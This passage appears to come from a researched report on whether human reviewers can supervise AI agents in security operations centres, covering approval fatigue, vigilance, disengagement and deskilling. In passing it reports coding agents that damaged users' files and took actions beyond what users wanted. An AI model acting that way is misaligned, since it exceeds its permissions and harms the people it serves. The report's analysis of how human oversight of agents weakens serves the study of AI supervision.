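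| Familiarisation | After constant use, analysts are less able to check independently |
| Normalisation | As trust grows, uncritical acceptance gradually becomes routine |
| Time pressure | Accepting the output is the quickest way through a heavy workload |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted people have less energy for critical thinking |
| Presentation bias | A wrong explanation can still be logical and coherent |
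| Identification | Analysts who share a decision with an AI system feel less responsible for it |

One SOC manager predicted how skipping reviews could become normal, but had not seen it happen. People find a language model useful in daily life, so they start using it at work. It does well there too, and one day they skip a review because that is easier. "And then they skip it again and again," the manager said, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. No single skipped review looks like a change of policy, and because most of the skipped reviews would have found nothing, each one seems to confirm that skipping was safe.

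Some interviewees argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought that models help junior staff most. If both are right, the people who gain most from an agent are the least able to check its work. In a traditional SOC, those people are the tier 1 analysts who handle triage.

A second check looks like added safety, so people can easily overlook the risk of sharing responsibility. The analyst may assume that the agent has examined the evidence, while the manager who installed the agent assumes that the analyst will. Each then has a reason to look less closely, and a wrong verdict can get past both without either comparing it with the logs.

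These are opinions about causes, which the interviews did not test. The participants were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, who had experience with language models, and people tend to overstate how carefully they check things. Thurner and colleagues interviewed them between January 2025 and April 2026, so their views on what models cannot do are perceptions from that period. Most did not yet think models were reliable enough for core decisions such as incident analysis, and some called deobfuscating malicious code an unsolvable problem for models. Agents have since taken over much routine triage.

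Human factors still matter as models improve. Even a very good model makes errors, and analysts get less practice at noticing them when they are rarer. One engineer reasoned, correctly, that over-reliance would not matter if a model never made errors.

### Approval fatigue

The largest set of figures on how people approve an agent's work comes from software development. For a long time, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users were accepting 93% of requests at the time, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

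A 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. A careful user would approve nearly all of those, just as a good analyst approves nearly all of an accurate agent's verdicts.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work, which suggests that they check plans more carefully. But a developer may reject a plan for other reasons, such as preferring another design, while a request to list the files in a folder leaves little to disagree with.

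Users who approve fewer of an agent's steps may still supervise it in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that figure had passed 40%. Over the same range, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Many experienced users had apparently moved from approving each step in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong, so a count of approvals alone would wrongly suggest that they had stopped paying attention.

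The most common reason for interrupting the agent was to supply missing information or a correction (32%), but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so not every interruption is a safety check. Supervising by interruption also requires seeing what the agent is doing. A developer can see the agent heading in the wrong direction and stop it, but an analyst who never opens the 195 closed alerts has no such chance to step in.

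An experiment with planted errors provides better evidence of inattention. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

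Fatigue could explain the decline, but people who click through quickly may also be the ones who reach the fiftieth request, so part of it could reflect which testers got that far. More important, the testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not harm their own projects, so people guarding their own files may well do better.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published the figures to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier, more cautious article, it reported that the version of the check at that time let through 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It also conceded that the switch was arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

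Independent surveys suggest that the same person often checks some of an agent's work carefully and some carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often. This association may arise because heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but knowing about the danger was evidently not enough to make developers review actions closely.

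Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people looked at a request for approval depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and how much time they had. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and should not count as a settled preference. A tool that stops asking after fifty approvals may therefore be basing a permanent rule on the user's fatigue.

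Some approval requests also give the reviewer too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Reports of damage can't show how often approvals go wrong, but they show why reading a request may not help. Users lose almost nothing by skipping a check that reveals so little, but the habit can carry over to requests where a check would have worked.

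How much of this applies to a SOC depends on what the analyst has to approve. Five written reports a day are unlikely to wear an analyst down by their number alone, though other work and boredom may still distract them. An analyst who has to approve 200 verdicts one by one is in much the same position as the Claude Code users. The 13.6% catch rate is a reason to worry about repeated approvals, but it can't be used as an estimate for SOCs because nobody has published a planted-error test as large as Anthropic's on security analysts.

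## Disengagement: loss of attention, loss of interest and refusal

Disengagement means withdrawing attention, interest or participation from supervising the agent. A person can lose one of these and keep the others. An analyst who approves reports without checking them may trust the agent, but may instead be struggling to concentrate or no longer care whether the verdicts are right. An enthusiastic analyst can lose concentration late in a night shift, and a bored one may keep checking carefully out of professional habit, at least for a while. An analyst who refuses to use the agent may be doing the work by hand and working harder than any of their colleagues.

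### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force recruited the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well radar operators kept watch. Mackworth simulated the job with a large clock-like dial. Its pointer made a short jump about once a second and, at long, irregular intervals, a double jump. Participants typically watched for two hours and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump. Their detection rate fell noticeably after about half an hour. Radar operators lost 10 to 15% of their efficiency in the same time, and the air force shortened their shifts. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

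Approving 200 short verdicts in a row is quite like watching Mackworth's clock, and the approval fatigue of people who use coding agents may be partly the same effect. Reading five long reports between other jobs is much less like it, because the decline in attention comes from watching continuously. That decline is therefore a better argument against long approval queues than against agents in general.

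People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested this by having each participant handle 300 emails in simulated clerical work. Depending on the participant, 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the rate, so a drop from 2% to 1% would reduce accuracy about as much as a drop from 20% to 10%. Sawyer and Hancock call the result a prevalence paradox, because a better filter makes people worse at catching the attacks that still get through.

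The experiment had only 33 participants, all students, according to a blog post by the security company Kaspersky. If the three groups were equal in size, the 1% group faced only 33 attacks between them, too few to establish the shape of the curve with much confidence. The prevalence effect has much broader support in psychology. Kaspersky adds that the researchers suspected people relaxed because they trusted the system to protect them. If so, trust in a tool can weaken attention even in someone who intends to check.

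An agent can make attacks more common or rarer for the analyst, depending on whether the analyst reviews the alerts it passes on or the ones it closes. Suppose again that 2 of 200 daily alerts are real attacks and that the agent wrongly closes 5% of attacks. Attacks then make up 1% of the original queue but nearly 40% of the five reports that reach the analyst. That should make it easier for the analyst to stay alert to them. Among the 195 closed alerts, only about 1 in 2,000 is an attack, which is twenty times rarer than in the original queue, so the earlier assumption that a reviewer recognises 60% of these attacks may be too high. Planting known attacks among the closed alerts would make attacks less rare there, so it might improve detection as well as measure it.

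### Out of the loop

Too little work can weaken an analyst's attention, and so can too much, which leads them to skip checks for lack of time. An underloaded analyst stops following events because nothing requires it. When the automation then fails, the analyst has to take over a situation they have not been following. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions from stored knowledge. When the system failed, people who had a poor grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Their grasp depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of a poor grasp was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

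In the SteamCleanup case, an analyst who does the lookups by hand has to identify the device before searching for its owner, and knows both by the time a verdict is due. An analyst who reads the agent's report sees the same facts but has not had to use them. This makes little difference if the report is complete. But if the agent stops working halfway through an attack, the analyst must work out which machines are affected and what the agent had already ruled out, while the attacker carries on. The analyst would start late even with their investigative skills intact.

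Automating only part of the task might keep the person involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which 30 people did a simulated control task at several levels of automation and had to recover from failures. A later study, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, notes that few researchers had examined the question systematically and that their results were somewhat mixed. Asking analysts to do one or two lookups themselves in each case is therefore reasonable to try, but it would use some of the time saved and may not keep them much more alert.

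### Losing interest in the work

Analysts can stay attentive and still lose interest in their work. The most direct experiments on AI and interest in work involve office writing. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four that Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues published in the journal *Scientific Reports*. About 3,500 participants did tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review for a subordinate. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second without it, while others did both unaided. Those who had used ChatGPT reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation, the desire to do a task for its own sake, and a 20% rise in boredom. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less in charge of what they had produced and so less connected to it.

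Motivation dropped when people went back to working alone. In a SOC, this would be like an analyst approving reports all morning and then having to investigate a case by hand. The experiments are weaker evidence on whether reviewing is itself dull, and boredom after one short task may be gone by the next day. Wu and Liu's team recommend that companies rotate staff between AI-assisted and independent tasks, which is slightly odd advice because each return to independent work repeats the switch that lowered motivation. Rotation might still help over weeks by keeping the work varied, but the experiments were too short to show this.

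Engagement also seems to depend on how much of the work people keep. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns managers that passive participation in the early stages of creative work can reduce satisfaction and quality, and that stronger writers may suffer more when AI takes over the creative part. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found work more meaningful when they took part in decisions with the AI and remained accountable for the outcome. An analyst who sees only a finished report has an equally passive role, although triage is not creative writing.

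SOC work could be demoralising well before language models arrived. *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), by Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues, traced burnout to several vicious cycles. The researchers did six months of anthropological fieldwork in a corporate SOC, then checked their explanation against field notes from a university SOC. A Microsoft blog post on the study describes four connected factors: skills, empowerment (the authority to make decisions), creativity and growth.

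The cycle often starts when a limited budget leads a company to fill its SOC with junior staff. Managers hesitate to let inexperienced analysts make decisions, so they give them set procedures to follow. Because the procedures leave little room for new approaches and the repetitive tasks give little reason to try them, the analysts learn slowly. Their skills stay low, and managers see no reason to trust them with more. The cycle can also work in an analyst's favour. An analyst with a little freedom can solve an unfamiliar problem, learn from it, and earn more freedom.

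An agent could push this cycle in either direction. In the later Banstola study, 15 tickets came from harmless traffic to a Cloudflare tunnel. If an analyst who recognises this traffic can add a note to the agent's instructions and see better verdicts the next day, they have solved a problem and gained some control over the system. If they can only press "reject" fifteen times, they learn that their local knowledge changes nothing. The software may be identical in both cases, but managers have given the analyst more authority over it in the first.

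*Before the Vicious Cycle Starts* (Thimmaraju, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's idea of "flow", or complete absorption in a task. People reach flow when a task is slightly harder than they can comfortably handle. They become anxious when it is far beyond their skills and bored when it is far below them. By this reasoning, the same agent could bore an expert who approves easy verdicts and overwhelm a newcomer who receives only the cases the agent could not settle. Thimmaraju and colleagues analysed 106 job advertisements, which show what employers ask for but not whether a mismatch between task and skill causes burnout. They present that link as a hypothesis still to be tested.

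### Refusing the tool or leaving the job

Analysts can also withdraw by avoiding the agent or ignoring its output. For *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations* (2025), Boughton and Reid surveyed 58 security professionals, most with more than five years of experience. Only 19% highly trusted AI recommendations, and another 34% partly trusted them. One respondent wrote, "If I can't see why it flagged something, I don't act on it."

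That refusal may be good judgement if the analyst sets aside the unexplained verdict and checks the logs, but not if they leave the alert in the queue. The study focused on machine-learning tools that spot anomalies or rank alerts, and excluded language models. An agent does explain its verdicts, which might persuade this respondent to accept them. But as the experiments on persuasive explanations showed, that could replace refusal with over-reliance.

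Unresolved conflicts can also wear analysts down. Drawing on four years of fieldwork in SOCs, Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues conclude in *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* that a SOC has to resolve its internal and external conflicts before it can keep improving, and that failing to do so can lead to burnout and make the SOC less effective. Such a conflict could easily arise over an agent's mistakes. The analysts who supervise the agent are well placed to notice its mistakes, but if nobody acts on their reports, they have little reason to keep reporting, and the SOC loses information it can hardly get any other way.

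Fear of losing their jobs gives analysts another reason to hold back, since they gain nothing by correcting an agent they expect to replace them. Some of Boughton and Reid's respondents worried about redundancy, although most described a change of duties instead. Fear was lower in organisations whose leaders paid for training and presented automation as an aid. These organisations may also treat their staff better in other ways, so the training and the message may not fully explain the difference.

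Merchant (2026), in *Why office workers are turning against AI*, reports a similar division in employee reviews analysed by the jobs website Glassdoor. Directors and more senior managers wrote most positively about AI, while insurance claims adjusters, who like analysts judge one case after another, were very negative. Merchant argues that attitudes to AI at work depend mainly on power. The reviews fit that view, since managers usually decide how a company uses AI and adjusters have to accept the decision. But the reviews don't prove it, because people choose whether to post one and AI may do some jobs better than others.

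Some people leave their jobs altogether. In a YouGov survey of 4,126 employees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 16% said colleagues had left in the past year after AI changed their work "beyond recognition". In addition, 14% had seen colleagues leave for AI-related reasons linked to reduced career progression, and 13% cited unsustainable workloads. YouGov ran the survey online between 10 July and 1 September in the UK, the Netherlands, Germany, the US and Japan. The figures come from a press release of 20 October 2026, *Scientists and engineers leaving jobs that AI has changed "beyond recognition"*, by SThree, a workforce consultancy that helps companies find technical specialists.

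The 16% is the share of respondents who reported a colleague's departure, not the share of workers who left. If one person leaves a department of 20, the departure rate is 5%, but all 19 remaining colleagues could answer yes if they know about it. Respondents also had to guess or repeat the leavers' reasons, and people who leave often give colleagues a tactful version. SThree benefits when employers worry about losing staff. The survey still suggests that some technical workers connect departures with changes in the work itself, but its results aren't specific to security analysts or the supervision of agents.

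High turnover in SOCs predates AI agents, so it can't be blamed on them. Dark Reading's *More Than 70% of SOC Analysts Experiencing Burnout* (2022) reported a poll by the automation company Tines in which 71% of 468 SOC analysts were experiencing burnout and nearly 65% were likely to change jobs within a year. Thimmaraju and colleagues attribute the 71% to a 2023 Tines report, but Dark Reading published it in March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. To attribute burnout to agents, a study has to show an increase over that already very high level.

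### Two reviewers, eight seconds each

Two reviewers could both approve every report after eight seconds, one because she is convinced that the agent is almost always right, the other because he no longer cares, even though he thinks it makes plenty of mistakes. Their approval rates, review times and scores on planted errors would look the same.

The earlier formula for when to check, p × d × L > c, shows how Rosa and Neil differ. Rosa believes that p, the chance of an error, is 1 in 10,000. If a check reveals 60% of errors and costs $15 of her time, it seems worthwhile to her only when a missed attack would cost more than $250,000. Neil would put p at 1 in 100. If he is right, the company loses an average of $2,000 each time he approves an unchecked alert that could cost $200,000. But Neil bears none of that loss and has to do all the checking himself, so a check never seems worthwhile to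 him.

Both then learn that the agent wrongly closed an attack. Rosa is surprised and raises her estimate to, say, 1 in 1,000. She now thinks a check is worthwhile whenever more than $25,000 is at stake, so she starts opening the logs for the $200,000 alerts. Neil had always assumed the agent made errors, so he carries on as before.

Suppose instead that an alert concerns a database whose loss would cost $1 million. Rosa checks it even if she hasn't seen the agent fail, because she cares about the outcome and the amount exceeds her threshold. If she thought the agent could never be wrong, she would approve even this alert without checking. Neil checks only if the higher stakes affect him personally, perhaps because a senior manager will read the report and ask who approved it.

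Rosa therefore needs evidence about the agent's errors, such as the results of rechecks and planted mistakes. Neil would learn nothing new from that evidence. He needs a reason to care, such as more interesting cases, some control over how the agent works, or a manager who acts on what he reports. Giving Rosa more control might even make matters worse, because she could use it to let the agent close more alerts without review. A reviewer who wants to check but keeps losing concentration needs a different remedy, such as shorter review sessions mixed with other work.

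Few people are as simple as Rosa or Neil, and a bored analyst may come to trust the agent because that excuses the boredom. Still, a SOC can learn something by privately asking reviewers how often they think the agent is wrong. If their estimates are far below the error rate found in rechecks, the problem is probably too much trust. If their estimates are realistic or even pessimistic and they approve everything anyway, more warnings about AI mistakes will probably do little.

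### The case that agents keep analysts engaged

Much of the work that agents take over was already tedious, such as copying addresses from one system into another. In Boughton and Reid's survey, 84% of respondents said AI had successfully filtered or reduced irrelevant alerts, and 62% said it had significantly changed their daily routine, including by giving them more time for investigation. "I spend less time being a log-monkey and more time being an analyst," one wrote. Another said their team had "stopped burning out every week". The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and relied on self-reports, but these respondents described the benefit that supporters of automation predict.

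Research in other workplaces gives some support. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* found that working with AI can moderately increase motivation when it makes work more meaningful and people more confident in their creativity. In *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) report that about half of the technology workers they surveyed felt more capable and excited because of AI, while the rest felt less sure of their value. An average would hide this split, and an SOC could easily have analysts in both groups.

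The best controlled evidence for the optimistic view is a benchmark study summarised in the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025). The alliance had 148 participants investigate two alerts, one about public access to files stored on Amazon's cloud service and one about a failed login in Microsoft's identity system. Some worked by hand and others used an agent made by Dropzone AI. Assessors scored how many of seven expected investigative steps each participant clearly covered. According to Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*, the company commissioned the study, participants were randomly assigned to the two groups, and those with the agent were using it for the first time.

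| Measure | By hand | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, change from first to second alert | −29% | −16% |
| Length of the steps described, change | −27% | +7% |
| Length of the conclusions, change | −20% | −14% |
| Correct conclusions, first and second alert | 68%, 63% | 97%, 85% |
| Average time, first and second alert | 105 min, 78 min | 58 min, 30 min |

People with the agent were faster and more often right on both alerts, and their work became less thorough by a smaller margin than that of people without it. They were assigned at random, so they are unlikely to have been better analysts to begin with. These results would be hard to explain if agents made people careless from the first hour.

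The alliance attributes the falling completeness to fatigue, but the drop may partly reflect the fact that the second alert was a different problem. Participants who worked by hand had also worked for 105 minutes before they reached the second alert, compared with 58 minutes for those with an agent. The comparison therefore does not show that an hour with an agent is less tiring than an hour without one. Being less tired because the work takes less time is a real benefit, but it may disappear if the employer fills the time saved with more alerts.

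Completeness is also an uncertain measure of attention here, because the agent's report already lists investigative steps and a participant could cover the expected ones by repeating them. Accuracy, however, fell between tasks by 12 percentage points with the agent and by 5 without it, although participants with the agent were still much more accurate. They may have begun to check less, or the agent may have handled the second alert less well. The published summaries don't separate the participants' errors from the agent's.

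Dropzone AI nevertheless concludes that quality normally declines over a shift and that work with AI "stays consistent". The agent's users spent an average of 88 minutes on the two investigations combined, about a fifth of an eight-hour shift, and the completeness of their investigations did decline. The tool's novelty may also have kept them interested. Researchers worry most that analysts will stop paying attention after an agent has been right for weeks, which a single session can't test.

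No published study appears to follow SOC analysts for months while they supervise an agent and repeatedly measure their attention and interest. Boughton and Reid called for longer studies. The fourteen-month field study by Banstola and colleagues shows that researchers can stay in a SOC long enough, but its ticket results concern how well the agent's verdicts held up, not whether the reviewers grew bored or careless. A useful first study could test the same analysts with planted errors in their first and sixth months with an agent, ask them each time how they felt about the work, and compare them with colleagues who still investigate by hand.

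## How analysts lose, or never gain, the skill to check

An analyst who distrusts the agent, cares about the outcome and opens the logs can still approve a wrong verdict because they don't recognise what the logs show. In the earlier formula for when to check, this analyst has a low d, the chance that a check reveals an error. Analysts have traditionally learned to recognise errors by investigating alerts themselves, and agents are taking over that work.

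### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), four decades before AI agents existed. In her account, designers think human operators are unreliable, so they automate as much as they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not automate, and also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

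Taking over from automation is harder than running the plant by hand used to be, because something has usually gone wrong by then. The operator needs more skill than average but has lost skill after months of watching. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and they build it by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience, because people who have never done the task lack a framework for making sense of the lessons.

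She observed that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand. The plants were "riding on their skills", which nobody could expect later generations of operators to have. A company can therefore automate, see no harm for years, and conclude that supervisors need little training. If 15% of a SOC's senior analysts leave each year, for example, more than half of those who learned the work by hand will have gone after five years.

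Checking an automatic system is difficult even for a skilled supervisor. A company installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because a person who can't weigh as many factors as the computer can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to think when the instructions run out. This closely fits junior SOC analysts, who typically follow playbooks, which are written procedures for handling each type of alert. She also wondered whether operators learn less about a plant when a display is so clear that they don't have to think about it. A well-written agent report could have the same effect on analysts. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest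 investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on studies of industrial plants and aircraft. Keeping a chemical process steady has little in common with reading logs, so when applied to analysts, the paper's claims are predictions that still need testing.

### Experts whose skills may fade

*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as the decline of abilities doctors had already acquired, caused by less independent practice. An expert who loses a skill may notice that a once-easy task has become hard, and may recover with some practice. Newcomers who never acquired the skill need different help, because they have to learn it from the beginning and have no earlier performance to compare with.

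The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) investigated whether doctors who use such a system get worse at examinations without it. They studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, according to The Hospitalist, the centres chose at random which examinations would use it.

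The researchers compared only examinations without AI. In the three months before the change, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The random assignment doesn't rule out other causes, because the comparison is between two periods and the assignment only decided which examinations in the later period used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that an existing trend, a different mix of patients or the season could explain the drop. The doctors may also have been busier. If about half of the later examinations used AI, the doctors did nearly 1,300 examinations in three months, up from 795. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of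 AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against blaming AI alone.

Detection rates fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

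| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, they did no better than before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, even though they had gained well over a year of experience. There was no clear sign that AI had taught them anything, but some of them did very few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest gain or loss.

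Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69, so a loss that large is unlikely in the Norwegian group, but a smaller one is still possible.

Both studies could still be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues also cite research in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. The Polish doctors may have got used to searching less widely without losing the ability to search well. That would also explain how experienced doctors could get worse within three months.

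SOC analysts who use an agent every day and occasionally investigate by hand are in much the same position as the Polish doctors. They may lose more practice than the doctors did, because a doctor with AI still steers the camera and inspects the whole bowel, while an analyst with an agent may do no investigating at all. There is little evidence on experts, however. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of deskilling and found only the Polish study. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on the subject.

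### Newcomers who learn with AI

To find out what newcomers fail to learn when they use AI, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, compared programmers learning with and without it. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. All of them had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request.

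Everyone then took a quiz on Trio, without AI help. It tested whether they understood the concepts and could read code and find errors in it, which people need to do to supervise AI-written code. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group had not worked significantly faster either, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

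The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had typically run into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, while those with AI had typically run into one. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned by working through these errors. That is plausible, though the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from AI use.

The researchers also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI group by how each person had used the assistant.

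| How people used the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
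| Repeatedly asked it to find errors or confirm the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Some programmers who used the AI assistant learned about as much as those without it, by trying to understand its answers. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so more capable or curious programmers may have asked better questions. Those who kept asking the assistant to check the code took longest and scored worst. An analyst who checks a report by asking the agent whether it is sure may learn just as little.

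The experiment lasted about an hour. Participants earned a flat fee, were told to work as fast as possible and didn't need Trio for their jobs. The experiment shows that AI can hinder learning something new, but not that programmers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because agents leave people even less to work out, but they didn't test this.

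### Triage as a training ground

Newcomers to security have largely learned the job through triage. At the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, 10 to 20 student analysts worked alongside two full-time analysts and two managers, so the SOC relied on the students for its daily work while it trained them. Most SOCs base their training on this kind of junior work, according to the vendor Strike48's summary of a report by the research company Gartner. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), an ethnographic study of SOC training, found that senior analysts use playbooks less than juniors do, which suggests that experience gradually replaces written procedures.

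Harmless alerts are useful for learning because they show what normal activity looks like. An analyst who investigates by hand for six hours a day, at 13 minutes per alert, works through nearly 7,000 alerts a year. A reviewer who receives five reports a day sees about 1,250, and the agent has already filtered out most of the ordinary cases. Many of the 7,000 are repetitive and teach little, so the loss in learning is probably smaller than the drop in volume. But a newcomer who has seen few ordinary alerts will find it harder to notice when one is odd.

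*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that security companies could destroy the training ground for their future experts. The companies would be left with people who can operate powerful agents but don't know the underlying systems well enough to work out why an agent has failed.

A SOC that hires fewer juniors saves money immediately, but the resulting shortage of senior analysts appears years later and affects every employer, including those that kept training people. No single SOC therefore has much financial reason to prevent the shortage. Gartner forecasts that by 2028 a third of senior security operations jobs will stay open for more than a year (D'Hoinne and Shoard, *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*).

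Gartner also predicts that foundational analysis skills will erode in 75% of SOC teams by 2030. Shoard explained why in Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (23 March 2025). Business leaders will push for automation to cut costs, training will shift from learning on the job toward data entry and building automated processes, and threat analysis expertise will become concentrated at vendors and outsourced providers.

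The reasoning is sensible, but the article does not explain where the 75% comes from or how much a team's skills must decline to count. Under a loose standard, a team could count because one analyst had forgotten a query language. The figure is the opinion of a company that sells advice on this subject, so it would be wrong to cite it as a measurement.

In the Organizational Behavior 2025 survey by the 451 Alliance, a technology research group, 72% of respondents said senior staff benefit most from AI, and 28% said juniors do. The group's article *Security for AI is creating an expertise paradox* says those who chose senior staff pointed to their ability to recognise invented information and correct their prompts. The article gives no sample size, and the survey's name suggests that it covered more than security.

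But experiments often find that AI helps less experienced workers more. It improved detection only among the less experienced Norwegian doctors, and Shen and Tamkin cite studies of call centres, consulting, legal work and writing in which less skilled workers gained most. This is probably because the AI supplies what juniors lack when it is right, whereas seniors have the advantage when it is wrong because they notice the error. A SOC could therefore see its juniors' results improve for months without learning whether they can catch the AI's mistakes.

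### If agents do the work better

Fading skills may not matter if agents do the work better than people. Suppose an agent misses 5 attacks in 100 and an analyst working alone misses 20. A company that keeps its analysts in practice so they can do the agent's job would be preserving the worse method.

But an analyst can be worse than the agent overall and still catch some of its mistakes. If the analyst's misses are unrelated to the agent's, the analyst will catch four of the five attacks the agent missed. If both find the same attacks hard, the analyst may catch none.

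A human check is most valuable when the person and the agent make different mistakes. Analysts who know their own network have information the agent lacks, such as which odd traffic comes from students' devices. In a Cybersecurity Dive report, Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud calls such undocumented practices "tribal knowledge" and describes models recommending actions that made no sense for a particular network. The analysts' advantage will shrink as organisations write down more of their knowledge for agents to use. Newcomers who learn mainly from an agent's reports may never gain that advantage, and may also pick up the agent's mistakes.

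The skills an analyst uses to investigate by hand are not all needed for checking.

| Skill | Does checking still need it? |
|---|---|
| Copying results between systems | No |
| Remembering query syntax and tool menus | Rarely, because the agent writes the queries |
| Seeing what a query would fail to find | Yes |
| Knowing which records would confirm or rule out an attack | Yes |
| Knowing what is normal on this network | Yes |
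| Investigating a whole case quickly by hand | Only when the agent is unavailable or can't be trusted |

*Toss If Perishable* makes a similar distinction and gives the features of specific SOC tools as an example of perishable knowledge. Losing this knowledge does little harm if the agent handles the tools.

Analysts used to learn what is normal on a network by searching and copying, and it is less clear that people can learn it without that work. Shen and Tamkin's results are mildly encouraging, because programmers who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it in. The manual work seems to have taught them little. A SOC may be able to drop the copying as long as newcomers still have to work out what the evidence means.

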